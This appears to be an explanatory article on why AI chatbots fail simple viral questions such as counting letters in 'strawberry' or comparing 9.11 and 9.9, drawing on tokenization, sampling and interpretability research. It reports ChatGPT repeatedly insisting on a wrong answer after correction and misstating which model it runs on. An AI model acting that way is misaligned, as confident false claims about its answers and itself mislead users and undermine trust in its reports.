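# Viral failures of AI chatbots: why simple errors happen, what they show and how they affect public trust

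## How chatbots produce answers and which of their errors get shared

Since 2024, simple mistakes by AI chatbots have circulated online as screenshots, videos and questions that anyone can copy. In a recent example, posted on X on September 13, 2026, a content creator known as Husk asks the Voice mode of OpenAI's ChatGPT how many times the letter e occurs in "seventeen". The correct answer is four. ChatGPT answers three, spells the word aloud, and answers three again. Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, reports that Husk pointed out the mistake about five times and that the final reply was still three. ChatGPT also wrongly identified its underlying model as GPT-6. An OpenAI employee replied to Husk that Voice was running an older model, GPT-Live-1.

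A shared failure is a chatbot error that spreads publicly as a screenshot, a video or a question others can try. The term applies regardless of how often the error occurs, how much it matters or whether the current version of the chatbot still makes it. Judging any of these requires some knowledge of how chatbots produce text.

### Tokens and sampling

Every chatbot runs on a language model, which developers train to predict the next piece of text and usually train further to answer questions and follow instructions. These pieces, called tokens, can be single characters, parts of words, whole words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that a token in English is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Capitals and spaces can change how text is divided, so "red", "Red" and "red" with a space in front of it may all be different tokens.

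The software first splits the user's question into tokens. The model uses these to compute a probability for each token that might come next. Wolfram (2023) gives the example of the unfinished sentence "The best thing about AI is its ability to", for which the model produces a ranked list of possible next words with their probabilities. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete. Because each pass starts from everything written so far, a wrong word early in an answer becomes part of the input for every word after it.

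The model usually picks by a weighted random draw, which engineers call sampling. Suppose that, for a question about letters, it gives "3" a probability of 70% and "2" a probability of 30%. About three users in ten will then read "2", and one user who asks twice may get both. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, in ten separate trials how many D's are in "DEEPSEEK" (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). It answered 2 or 3 each time, though the word has one D, so asking again would not have helped. Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better, with some answers as high as 6 and 7.

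Operators can remove the random draw by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, so that the software always chooses the most probable token, but answers can still differ. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the remaining variation to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of the additions. The resulting tiny difference can then change which of two almost equally probable tokens the software chooses.

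If someone repeats the question from a screenshot and the chatbot answers correctly, that does not show that the screenshot was fake or that the developer has fixed the error.

### Reasoning mode

In the basic loop, the first token the model outputs is already part of the answer. In reasoning mode, the model first writes out intermediate steps, then produces the answer from text that includes them. For a letter count, the steps might be a numbered list of the letters. OpenAI's systems leave these reasoning tokens out of the visible answer, but developers who pay by the token are still charged for them.

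ChatGPT has a setting for how much the model reasons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, as it stood in late November 2026, lists Instant for fast replies, then Medium, High and Extra High, and Pro for difficult tasks. According to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, the same model produces both the instant replies and the deeper reasoning for subscribers to the Plus and Pro plans. One model can therefore fail a question at one setting and pass it at another. The setting also does not adjust to the difficulty of the question. OpenAI says that on those plans, Instant stays Instant even if the user types "think harder".

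### Models and products

ChatGPT is the product that users see, which combines one or more models with instructions, tools and rules for choosing between the models. Two people who type the same question into ChatGPT on the same day may get answers from different models. In late November 2026, users of the free plan and the low-cost Go plan got GPT-5.6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest model in its family. Plus subscribers had GPT-6 or its update GPT-6.2, and several higher plans also included GPT-6 Pro.

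The gap has been widest in the voice feature, which in April 2026 still ran on a model from the era of GPT-4o, released in 2024. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, thought this was far from obvious to most people, who would expect the AI they can speak with to be the smartest one. On July 8, 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-Live, a family of voice models that can listen and speak at the same time. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), GPT-Live keeps the conversation going and passes questions that need a web search or longer reasoning to another model, initially GPT-5.5. Paying users got GPT-Live-1 and free users got a smaller version, GPT-Live-1 mini.

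On September 9, OpenAI (2026) announced that Voice could pass harder questions to GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, depending on the user's plan. Husk posted the "seventeen" clip four days later. An OpenAI employee replied to the clip and confirmed that Voice had not passed the question on. Husk asked why a user's objection did not trigger a second check by the stronger model, and the employee called that a "good point". The clip therefore shows a fault in the ChatGPT Voice product, including its rules for when to pass a question on. GPT-6 was not involved in the answer. The clip is also a reason not to rely on a chatbot's account of which model it runs on.

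In April 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy drew a wider conclusion from the voice videos. In a post that The Decoder reported, he argued that two groups are talking past each other: people who laugh at the errors of free or outdated models, and people who use the newest models for professional programming, mathematics and research.

### Fluent wording and correct content

Nothing in the phrasing of the "seventeen" answers marked them as wrong. The explanation begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false and consists only of examples of fluent language. Large models rarely get spelling or matching brackets wrong because these follow regular patterns. Since birthdays don't, a model that has learned the form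 of a sentence about a birthday can complete it with any date, and the sentence will read equally well. A fluent statement by a model that is false, or has no basis in its sources, is usually called a hallucination.

Kalai and colleagues, three of the four from OpenAI, prove that cleaner training text would not remove the problem. Their argument links writing true statements to recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements and half are randomly chosen errors, and the task is to sort them. Any language model can serve as the sorter: count an item as valid if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold, namely one divided by the number of possible errors. The paper then derives a lower bound on how often the model will generate errors:

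error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of possible errors, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities match real frequencies. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is very small because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and the authors argue that δ is small after pretraining. That leaves roughly twice the sorting error. A related result is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

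"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports a test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce such errors, but the scoring on most tests of progress encourages guessing. These tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing a person's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while admitting ignorance has none. In OpenAI's results for SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, its o4-mini model got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. A ranking by right answers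 alone puts o4-mini ahead, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

OpenAI does not regard hallucinations as inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. The birthday argument explains only some errors. You can count the e's in "seventeen" by following a simple rule, so miscounted letters need another explanation.

### Why some errors spread

The chatbot errors that get shared are the ones lay people can spot at a glance, which are not necessarily the most harmful. Anyone who can spell can check a chatbot's count of the e's in "seventeen", but wrong birthdays seldom become famous. Kalai and colleagues also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different wrong one. All three titles sound plausible, so a reader would have to look up the real one to notice the error.

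In *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry*, Sarkar (2025) argues that people share such answers because they asked the question to have something to talk about. Someone who asks a chatbot how many r's are in "strawberry" already knows the answer, and a correct reply would disappoint them. Sarkar therefore argues that the "stupid" answer is the correct one, since it is what the user wanted. He quotes a statement from May 2024 that fits this argument, in which Google said that practically no one had asked its search engine how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread. The essay, by a researcher in human-computer interaction, interprets posts and articles from 2024 and does not measure sharing or survey readers.

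Sarkar attributes the humour to the contrast between a system's impressive abilities and its failure on a question that looks trivial. He mentions two philosophical theories of laughter, one based on violated expectations and one on feeling superior, but does not choose between them. In his account, the joke is at the expense of an imaginary naive user, whom everyone in the conversation pictures believing the answer and putting glue on the pizza. Sarkar suspects that those who laugh partly recognise themselves in this user, because otherwise the joke would be mere cruelty towards people who cannot tell sense from nonsense.

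On this account, an answer spreads widely when it is short, when anyone with common sense can see that it is absurd, and when the system gets the question wrong reliably enough for newcomers to join in. One example is the car wash question of early 2026. MotorBiscuit's *The viral car wash test is exposing a hilarious blind spot* prints a version in which a user wants to wash a car and asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 40 metres away. People changed the distance, tried the question on ChatGPT, Grok and Claude, and posted the replies.

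A confident tone also makes an error more likely to be shared. If ChatGPT had answered "three, but please check", Husk would have had very little to film. Sandlin (2026), in *ChatGPT failures make for truly hilarious content*, recommends Husk's conversations with ChatGPT as lunch-break viewing and calls them "infuriatingly hilarious". Much of what makes them infuriating is ChatGPT's repeated flat denials.

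Sarkar's condition that the failure be reliable applies better to copied questions than to videos. Someone recording a video needs to get the error only once, and viewers cannot tell how many attempts came before it. Even a copied question doesn't have to fail every time, because sampling can produce different answers to the same question. If a chatbot gets a question wrong one time in a hundred and a thousand people try it, about ten of them will have a wrong answer to post.

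### Timeline, 2024 to 2026

Sarkar's appendix of examples, which he last checked in October 2024, documents the cases from that year.

| Date | Product or model | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above search results | Advice to put glue on pizza and to eat at least one small rock a day |
| By October 2024 | GPT-3.5, Claude, Llama and others | Two r's in "strawberry"; 9.11 as a larger number than 9.9 |
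| 2025 | ChatGPT and other chatbots | Attempts to show a seahorse emoji, which does not exist |
| December 2025 | ChatGPT | No help for Husk during a staged police stop, in a video that the blog Boing Boing features |
| Early 2026 | ChatGPT and other chatbots | Advice to walk to a car wash |
| July 2026 | ChatGPT Voice (GPT-Live-1) | Two e's in "seventeen" |
| September 2026 | ChatGPT Voice (GPT-Live-1) | Three e's in "seventeen" |

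People often repeat old questions when a company releases a new model. The July entry dates from the launch of GPT-Live-1, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Just Can’t Beat This TikToker* (2026) covered it the next day. An earlier Husk video, in which ChatGPT fails to set a timer, had already reached OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Another user asked the new voice model the "strawberry" question, which most models could answer by then, and it answered incorrectly.

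## Counting the r's in "strawberry"

"Strawberry" has three r's, but in the summer of 2024 ChatGPT often counted two. *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* (2024), a blog post from August 10, reproduces an exchange that was spreading on the social network Mastodon. ChatGPT answers two, and repeats that answer when the user asks whether it is sure. The user then asks for the r's in "straw" and "berry" separately. ChatGPT finds one in "straw" and two in "berry" and adds them up to three, but maintains that the combined word has only two. The blogger asked ChatGPT the opening question and got the same answer.

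By late August such exchanges had reached other platforms. Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024), a post on a linguistics blog, collects several of them. A Bluesky user called one "the screenshot I show everyone who tells me they're using AI for anything". The novelist John Scalzi complained that a chatbot could agree there was a third r and then return to the wrong number in the same conversation. One reader commented that the counts for "raspberry" and "loganberry" were correct. Another got GPT-3.5 to accept any number of r's up to seven by raising the count one at a time. A chatbot may therefore accept a correction without having counted the letters.

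### OpenAI's "Strawberry" project

The question spread while "Strawberry" was also in the news as the code name of an OpenAI project. In July 2024, Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name 'Strawberry'* (2024) revealed that the project aimed to build models capable of advanced reasoning. Altman alluded to the name in August by showing the strawberries in his garden, and Language Log asked whether the project would give models the ability to count.

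OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, on September 12. Metz (2024) reported for Bloomberg that the model was known internally as Strawberry. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explains that training taught o1 to break hard steps into simpler ones and to correct its mistakes. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74%.

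OpenAI also used the joke in its publicity. Xataka On's *o1 Doesn't 'Reason' and Isn't an AGI* describes a demonstration video in which OpenAI researcher Hyung Won Chung gives o1 the strawberry question and gets the right answer. Chung explained that a model with built-in reasoning can review its own output. Many people assumed that the project was named after the question, but Willison quotes Noam Brown, another OpenAI researcher, as saying that the team had picked a random word and the match was a coincidence. Reuters had seen an internal document about the project in May, about three months before the Mastodon exchange spread, which fits Brown's account.

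Futurism's *Counting Letters* reports that some users found the preview version of o1 still occasionally miscounted the r's. GPT-4o also remained available in ChatGPT, and Language Log's *The cosmic jam from whence it came* reports that it still answered "2" two weeks after o1's launch.

### GPT-5 and "blueberry"

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and advertised it as having PhD-level expertise. That evening Healy (2025), a sociologist, posted a conversation in which ChatGPT counted three b's in "blueberry", which has two. ChatGPT explained its answer and defended it against objections, with interjections such as "Yep" and "Nope". Healy wrote that he had met PhDs with the same commitment to "their particular blueberry". Sherwood News covered the exchange and a similar failure, in which GPT-5 listed Indiana and Illinois among the US states with an r in their names.

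One of Healy's students asked the same question and got the right answer. Random sampling could explain the difference, and so could ChatGPT's router, which at that time sent some questions to a fast model and others to a reasoning model. Altman later said the router had been out of order around the launch. The router cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 Chat, the fast model, often miscounted the b's even when developers' software called it directly.

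Some readers advised Healy to phrase the question more carefully. Healy replied that a company cannot sell a product as a genius that understands ordinary language and then blame users when it fails at something trivial. This is an objection to OpenAI's marketing, and it holds whatever caused the miscount.

### What the model receives

The usual explanation for these errors is that models work with tokens and never see letters. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, show how the tokenizer of GPT-4, the program that divides its text, splits the word:

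str / aw / berry

The tokenizer then replaces each token with its number in a fixed list. *Enhancing LLM Character-Level Manipulation via Divide and Conquer* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "linguistics", which is split into "ling", "u" and "istics" and reaches the model as 3321, 84 and 7592. These numbers don't show which letters the tokens contain. To count the r's in "strawberry" in one step, a model must have learned during training that "str" has one r, "aw" none and "berry" two. It must then add 1 + 0 + 2 before it writes the first token of its answer.

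When "strawberry" starts with a capital S, GPT-4's tokenizer splits it into "Str", "aw" and "berry" instead. If the word is in capitals and follows a quotation mark, the pieces are "'S", "TR", "AW", "B" and "ERRY". Rabe and colleagues list 16 ways of writing the word, which use 22 different tokens in total. A model has to learn the spelling of each token separately.

Models nevertheless learn a lot about spelling. Xiong and colleagues asked Gemma2-9B, a small open model from Google, to spell 814 English words that are each a single token in its vocabulary, and it got 97.4% right. It did much worse when asked whether a word contains a particular letter. For some letters, its false "yes" answers outnumbered the correct ones by more than ten to one. The model had evidently learned the spellings but could not reliably use them to answer questions about letters.

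### Why writing out the letters helps

If the model first writes s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y, each letter becomes a separate token that the model can read back as input for the next step. It can also keep a running total in the text, marking the third letter as r number one, the eighth as number two and the ninth as number three. At each step, the model then only has to check one letter and add one if it is an r. Finally, it copies the last total as its answer.

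When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many D's are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K". DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spells the word out, checks each letter and reliably gets 1. Letter counts, unlike birthdays, follow a rule, so the researchers classify these errors as due to "poor models", meaning models that either cannot represent the rule or have not learned it well.

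For questions with one right answer among C options, they prove a lower limit on errors of this type:

error rate ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt

Here opt is the lowest error rate that any model of a given design can reach when sorting right answers from wrong ones. The paper illustrates this with the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the previous two. Such a model should complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". In both cases it bases its prediction only on "out of", so it can't sort the endings better than chance, and opt is 1/2. With two options, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 1/2 × 1/2, so the model gets at least half of these sentences wrong however much text it trains on.

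Kalai and colleagues do not calculate opt for DeepSeek-V3, so the formula does not predict how often V3 should miscount. Instead, they compare V3 with R1 and assume that the two models had similar training data. They also consider whether questions about letters might be rare in that data. A commenter on Language Log had suggested this in 2024, reasoning that people who have just typed a word have no need to ask about its letters. Kalai and colleagues think this may contribute, but that the quality of the model matters more, because reasoning models count correctly.

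Spelling a word out does not guarantee a correct answer. Xiong and colleagues asked Llama 3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, whether "hello" contains the letter a. It went through the letters and correctly found that none of the first four was an a, but then concluded that the fifth was, which did not follow from the steps it had written.

### How much tokens explain

If splitting words into tokens were the main cause of miscounts, accuracy should depend on how a word is split. Uzan and Pinter (2026) tested this in *CHARBENCH*. They drew 175,000 strings of four to ten characters from ordinary text and generated questions about them, such as how many times s occurs in "mississippi". Seven models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B, had to reply with only a number, so they could not write out the letters.

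On average, the models counted a given letter correctly 77% of the time. GPT-4o did best with 89%, and Llama-3.3-70B did worst with 62%. Uzan and Pinter then calculated how strongly accuracy correlated with various properties of the question. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and a negative correlation means that accuracy falls as the property increases.

| Property | Average of seven models | GPT-4o |
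|---|---|---|
| How often the letter occurs | −0.31 | −0.34 |
| Length of the word | −0.21 | −0.10 |
| Average length of its tokens | −0.14 | −0.08 |
| Number of tokens | −0.05 | 0.01 |

The number of tokens hardly matters for this task, and the correct count matters most. Models had more trouble with letters that occur several times, and they tended to count too few. "Strawberry" is difficult both because it has ten letters, the longest length in the test, and because it has three r's, so two is the kind of wrong answer one would expect. Even the strongest correlation, −0.34 between the correct count and GPT-4o's accuracy, is modest, however. Squaring it shows that the correct count accounts for roughly 12% of the variation in whether GPT-4o answers correctly. The models also rarely missed the same questions, so a word that one chatbot gets wrong may cause another no difficulty.

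Tokens had a clearer effect when the models had to locate a letter. Uzan and Pinter asked for the position of a letter's first or last occurrence, and average accuracy was 44% for the first and 32% for the last. For GPT-4o, the best predictor of whether it answered correctly was the length of the token containing the letter, with correlations of about −0.25 in both tasks. A long token seems to obscure where its letters are more than which letters it contains.

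These results do not rule out tokens as part of the cause. All seven models receive tokens, so the test compares words with different splits and doesn't show how the same models would do if they received letters. Rabe and colleagues came closer to that comparison by training two small models of about 800 million parameters (the adjustable values that training sets) on the same text in the same order. In one model, they added spelling information to each token's internal representation. That model counted letters correctly in 27.4% of cases, against 12.6% for the ordinary one. When each was asked once to complete a sentence about the r's in "strawberry", the ordinary model wrote 2 and the other wrote 3.

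Access to the letters more than doubled the score, but almost three-quarters of the counts were still wrong. Neither model could write any of 100 words backwards, and both usually repeated the normal spelling. Models of this size are also far weaker than any chatbot that people use. Xiong and colleagues found further evidence in larger models. Putting spaces between the letters of 1,000 words raised the median probability of a correct first token in a letter-editing task by 143%.

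A newer test, *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026), asked open models for the total number of letters in a word. Without reasoning, accuracy fell from 97.7% for English words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. This result can be reconciled with CharBench. Words with more tokens are usually longer, and length alone makes counting harder, so the split into tokens cannot account for the whole fall. The task also differs from the strawberry question because it involves every letter in the word. When CharBench's models had to count the distinct letters in a word, which also involves every letter, the correlation with the number of tokens was −0.14, about three times as strong as for a single letter.

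Larni and colleagues also compared English words with random strings of the same length. Random strings are unfamiliar, but tokenizers cut them into smaller pieces, with 1.9 characters per token compared with 3.2 for English. The difference in accuracy was significant in only 25 of the 197 comparisons across their tasks, and random strings were easier in 23 of those 25. Smaller pieces therefore seem to help somewhat, as the token explanation predicts.

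The experiments partly support the usual explanation. Tokens hide the letters in a word, so a model must learn spellings that a person can read. But models learn many of those spellings, and they also make errors in the counting itself. The number of times the letter occurs predicts their mistakes better than the number of tokens does.

### Correct counts inside small models

Several studies from 2026 looked for that fault inside open models, whose internal activity researchers can inspect. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers for every token. After the last layer, the model turns the list for the question's last token into probabilities for the next token.

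In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) gave 10,000 letter-counting questions to versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The correct answers were split equally among 1, 2 and 3, and the models had to answer without intermediate steps. The basic versions scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Most Qwen and Gemma models nearly always gave the same answer, typically 1, while Llama's answers were spread almost evenly over the three numbers.

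The researchers then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the correct count from the numbers inside each layer. On words it had not been trained on, the probe was right more than 80% of the time in most layers, even when the model answered wrongly. In a second experiment, they converted the numbers from each layer into answer probabilities, as if the model had stopped there. On questions that Qwen2.5-3B got wrong, the last layer raised the probability of its usual answer, 1, by about 30%. In Llama-3.2-3B, the increase averaged 7%. Datta and colleagues conclude that these models work out the count, but a few components near the end then suppress it.

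A probe can show that information is present in a model even if the model may be unable to use it. The researchers trained the probe to find the count using thousands of labelled examples, but the rest of the model had no such help. The probe's accuracy also dropped at the end of the question, where the model begins its answer, so some of the information may be lost before that point. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not establish the full causal picture.

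Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, provides more direct evidence from a related task. The models had to count how often "apple" appears in a list that repeats it ten times. Each "apple" is one token, so splitting words into tokens cannot cause the error. Llama-3.2-1B answered 8 and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14, every time. Probes could read the correct count almost perfectly in every layer of the 1B model, even in the layer where a single component replaced the leading answer with 8, about seven-eighths of the way through. When Venkatesh switched that component off, the wrong answer changed, which shows that the component helps cause it. Putting commas between the words corrected the 3B model but made no difference to the 1B model.

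Larger models can fail in a similar way. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, asked seven open models with 14 to 72 billion parameters for the number of items in a list. When a model answered wrongly, a probe still recovered the right number in 85% to 96% of cases. The pattern of errors varied by model. Qwen 32B often gave an even number for a list of odd length, whereas Llama 70B counted too few. Weakening and reversing the output of one late component corrected 20% to 25% of the odd-to-even errors in two Qwen models, but only 5.5% in Gemma 27B, which makes the same kind of mistake. In one run on Qwen 32B, this change corrected 84 answers but spoiled 182 that had been right.

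These findings may not carry over to the frontier models behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Datta and colleagues say their results leave open what happens in much larger systems. They found no improvement between their smaller and larger models, but in Venkatesh's test the 1.5B Qwen model miscounted the apples, while the 3B and 7B Qwen models counted them correctly. Only Datta and colleagues studied letters. Since a repair failed to transfer from Qwen to Gemma, there is little reason to expect the same mechanism in GPT-6. All three papers also concentrate on answers that a model gives without writing out the steps, which is how a chatbot answers when reasoning mode is off.

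### Letter counting in 2026

By July 2026, most models could answer the original strawberry question, with or without reasoning. This is weak evidence that they can count letters in general, because developers may have trained them on such a famous example. Rabe and colleagues found that recent models still made mistakes when the question was changed slightly.

SyntaxBench, published in October 2026, gives a broader picture of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Larger models did considerably better. With four worked examples in the prompt and no reasoning, Qwen3.5 gave the correct length of a word or random string in 70% of cases at 2 billion parameters, 88% at 9 billion and 96% at 27 billion. Reasoning helped most with difficult words. For English words of six or more tokens, accuracy without examples was 75% with reasoning and 46% without. The benefit for any single model is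 probably smaller, because the two figures cover partly different models and the weakest one, Qwen3.5-2B, ran only without reasoning.

Reasoning looks less helpful when the same model is tested with and without it. Gemma4-31B did about equally well in both modes on the tasks it had nearly mastered. Qwen3.6-27B recognised palindromes, words that read the same backwards, in 95% of cases without reasoning and 89% with it. All the models did badly on long texts. When Larni and colleagues asked for the passage between two character positions in a document of several hundred words, the best result was 6.75%, from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B in reasoning mode.

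Neither benchmark includes the leading closed models of late 2026. Uzan and Pinter left out models whose tokenizers are not public, and Larni and colleagues tested only open ones. Evidence of how GPT-6 and the newest Claude models perform on this task therefore comes mainly from individual users' attempts. A product can avoid the problem by having the model run code that counts the letters, which works for a word of any length. But the product has to either run the code or pass the question to a reasoning model, and ChatGPT Voice did neither when it miscounted the e's in "seventeen".

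## Questions that look like familiar ones: 9.11 against 9.9, and altered riddles

Some viral failures involve questions that need no counting and very little working out. These questions closely resemble text that appears often in the training data, and the chatbot gives an answer that fits the familiar text instead of the question it was asked.

### Whether 9.11 is larger than 9.9

In July 2024, people were asking chatbots which is bigger, 9.11 or 9.9. IT Services Circle's *Why Large Language Models Mistake 9.11 > 9.9*, an undated blog post, credits the prompt engineer Riley Goodside with discovering that GPT-4o, Google's Gemini Advanced and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet all chose 9.11. The question had reached the Chinese press by July 18. TechNode's *large language models are rubbish at elementary level math* (2024) reports that GPT-4o and two Chinese chatbots, Moonshot's Kimi and ByteDance's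 Doubao, got it wrong. Baidu's chatbot got it right by comparing the parts after the decimal point, and Tencent's Hunyuan did so by subtracting 9.9 from 9.11 and getting a negative number.

In some ordinary settings, 9.11 comes after 9.9. September 11 follows September 9, software version 9.11 is usually newer than version 9.9, and Bible verse 9:11 follows verse 9:9 of the same book. In each case, the two numbers are separate whole numbers, and 11 is more than 9. As decimals, 9.9 is larger because it is nine and 90 hundredths, while 9.11 is nine and 11 hundredths. TechNode reports that ChatGPT and Kimi corrected themselves when users added "in terms of numerical value". This suggests that the models had followed one of the other readings, although a second attempt can also succeed by chance.

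Transluce, a non-profit research lab, looked for these readings inside Llama-3.1-8B in October 2024. Its tool, Monitor, lists the neurons (individual units within a layer) that are most active while the model answers and describes the text that usually activates each one. When the model answered that 9.11 was larger than 9.8, the active neurons included some that respond to the September 11 attacks and others that respond to Bible verses. When Transluce set the activity of such neurons to zero, the model answered correctly. This is better evidence than the reworded prompts because the wording of the question stayed the same, though it comes from one small model.

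Other researchers explain the error by the way models handle numbers. The survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes it to how text is split into tokens. A tokenizer often splits 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9", so the model compares 11 with 9. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, propose that models store a number as a series of digits and have no direct representation of its size. They asked Llama 3 8B which of two numbers below 1,000 was larger, using pairs that differed in one digit. A system that judged by size should do best when the hundreds digit differed, because numbers such as 121 and 921 are far apart. Llama did worst on these pairs, getting 92% right, compared with 94% when the units differed and 97% when the tens did. Each of these numbers is a single token, so splitting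 cannot have caused the errors.

The digit theory does not by itself explain the 9.11 error. Comparing 9.11 and 9.9 digit by digit from the left gives the right answer, because the first digits that differ are 1 and 9. The error appears only if the model treats "11" as eleven.

Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, tested Llama-3.1-8B on the same question in three formats. The model was always right when the prompt was a plain question ending in "Answer:", and always wrong when the prompt used the labels "Q:" and "A:". In its official chat format, it was wrong in 95% or 100% of runs; the paper gives both figures. Sandoval ran each format 1,000 times, but with the temperature at zero, so the repetitions add little. Because the same two numbers produced opposite answers in different formats, the way they split into tokens cannot alone determine the answer.

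Sandoval also tried four other pairs. In the "Q:" and "A:" format, the model was wrong about 10.9 and 10.11 but right about three pairs that contain the same trap:

- 8.7 and 8.12
- 7.85 and 7.9
- 3.4 and 3.25

If the model compared the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers, it would have failed on every pair. Transluce's result suggests that 9.11 might be a special case because September 11 is a famous date, but that would not explain the result for 10.11. Five pairs are too few to determine the cause.

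To find where the formats diverge, Sandoval copied the model's attention output from a run in the plain format into a run in the failing one. Attention is the mechanism by which a model uses earlier tokens when it processes a later one. Copying the output of layer 10 corrected the answer every time, and copying it in the opposite direction made a right answer wrong. Layers 9 and 11 had no such effect. The fix did not work for 10.9 and 10.11, so even errors that look alike may have different causes.

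GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 all date from 2024. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* still described the error as pervasive in August 2026, but the tests on those older models do not show whether GPT-6 makes the same error.

### Riddles without the trick

In a well-known riddle from the 1970s, a boy and his father are in a car accident. At the hospital, the surgeon refuses to treat the boy because "he's my son!" The surgeon is his mother, and the riddle stumps people who assume that surgeons are men. For a study published in July 2025, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, and colleagues in Israel changed the text to explicitly make the boy's father the surgeon. Some chatbots still answered that the surgeon must be the mother.

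Text prediction may explain this error. The altered riddle shares most of its words with the original, and the explanation that the surgeon is the mother repeatedly follows those words in the training text. Only the added statement about the father points to a different answer. If the familiar words influence the prediction more than that statement does, "mother" becomes the most probable reply.

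People can alter the river-crossing puzzle in the same way. In the original, a man has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across in a boat with room for him and one of them. He can't leave the wolf alone with the goat, or the goat alone with the cabbage. If the question mentions only a man and a goat, they can cross together in one trip. A model that reproduces the old solution will have the man row back and forth, perhaps to fetch a wolf and a cabbage that aren't in the question.

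The Mount Sinai researchers found the same kind of error in a case closer to medical practice. In a standard ethics problem, religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child's life. When the researchers changed the problem so that the parents had already agreed, many models still recommended overriding their refusal. The hospital's announcement gives no error rates and does not list the models that failed, so it shows only that the error occurs. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* describes a related weakness on medical questions that depart from the usual textbook pattern. It compares the models' behaviour to the Einstellung effect, the human tendency to keep using a familiar method when a problem needs a different one.

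In the altered surgeon and transfusion cases, the model overlooks a decisive fact that is stated in the text. The car wash question is different because it leaves the decisive condition unstated, namely that the car has to be at the car wash.

### One problem in several versions

Models' answers can also be unstable when a problem has no famous original. In *Alice in Wonderland*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) gave models a short problem of their own: "Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have?" The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. The researchers used four versions of the problem and three sets of instructions. On average, GPT-4o was right 65% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 43%. Most models stayed below 20%, and the researchers estimate that guessing a small number would give about 10%.

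Accuracy varied widely between versions of the problem, which the averages don't show. GPT-4 was almost never right when Alice had four sisters and one brother, and almost always right when she had four brothers and one sister. The researchers describe the versions as the same problem with different numbers, but the order of brothers and sisters also changes between these two, so the numbers may not be the whole cause.

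Follow-up questions ruled out some simple explanations. The same models did well when asked how many girls there were in total, which requires the same sum, M + 1. They could also give the correct number of brothers for Alice's sister. Adding the sentence "Alice is female" raised the average score, even though the original question already referred to Alice as "she".

These results date from 2024 and mostly concern models that companies have since replaced, although Nezhurina and colleagues found that the performance of the early reasoning models o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 also varied widely across versions of the problem. The study shows that a right answer to one version was a poor predictor of a right answer to the next, but it does not identify any text that the models were recalling.

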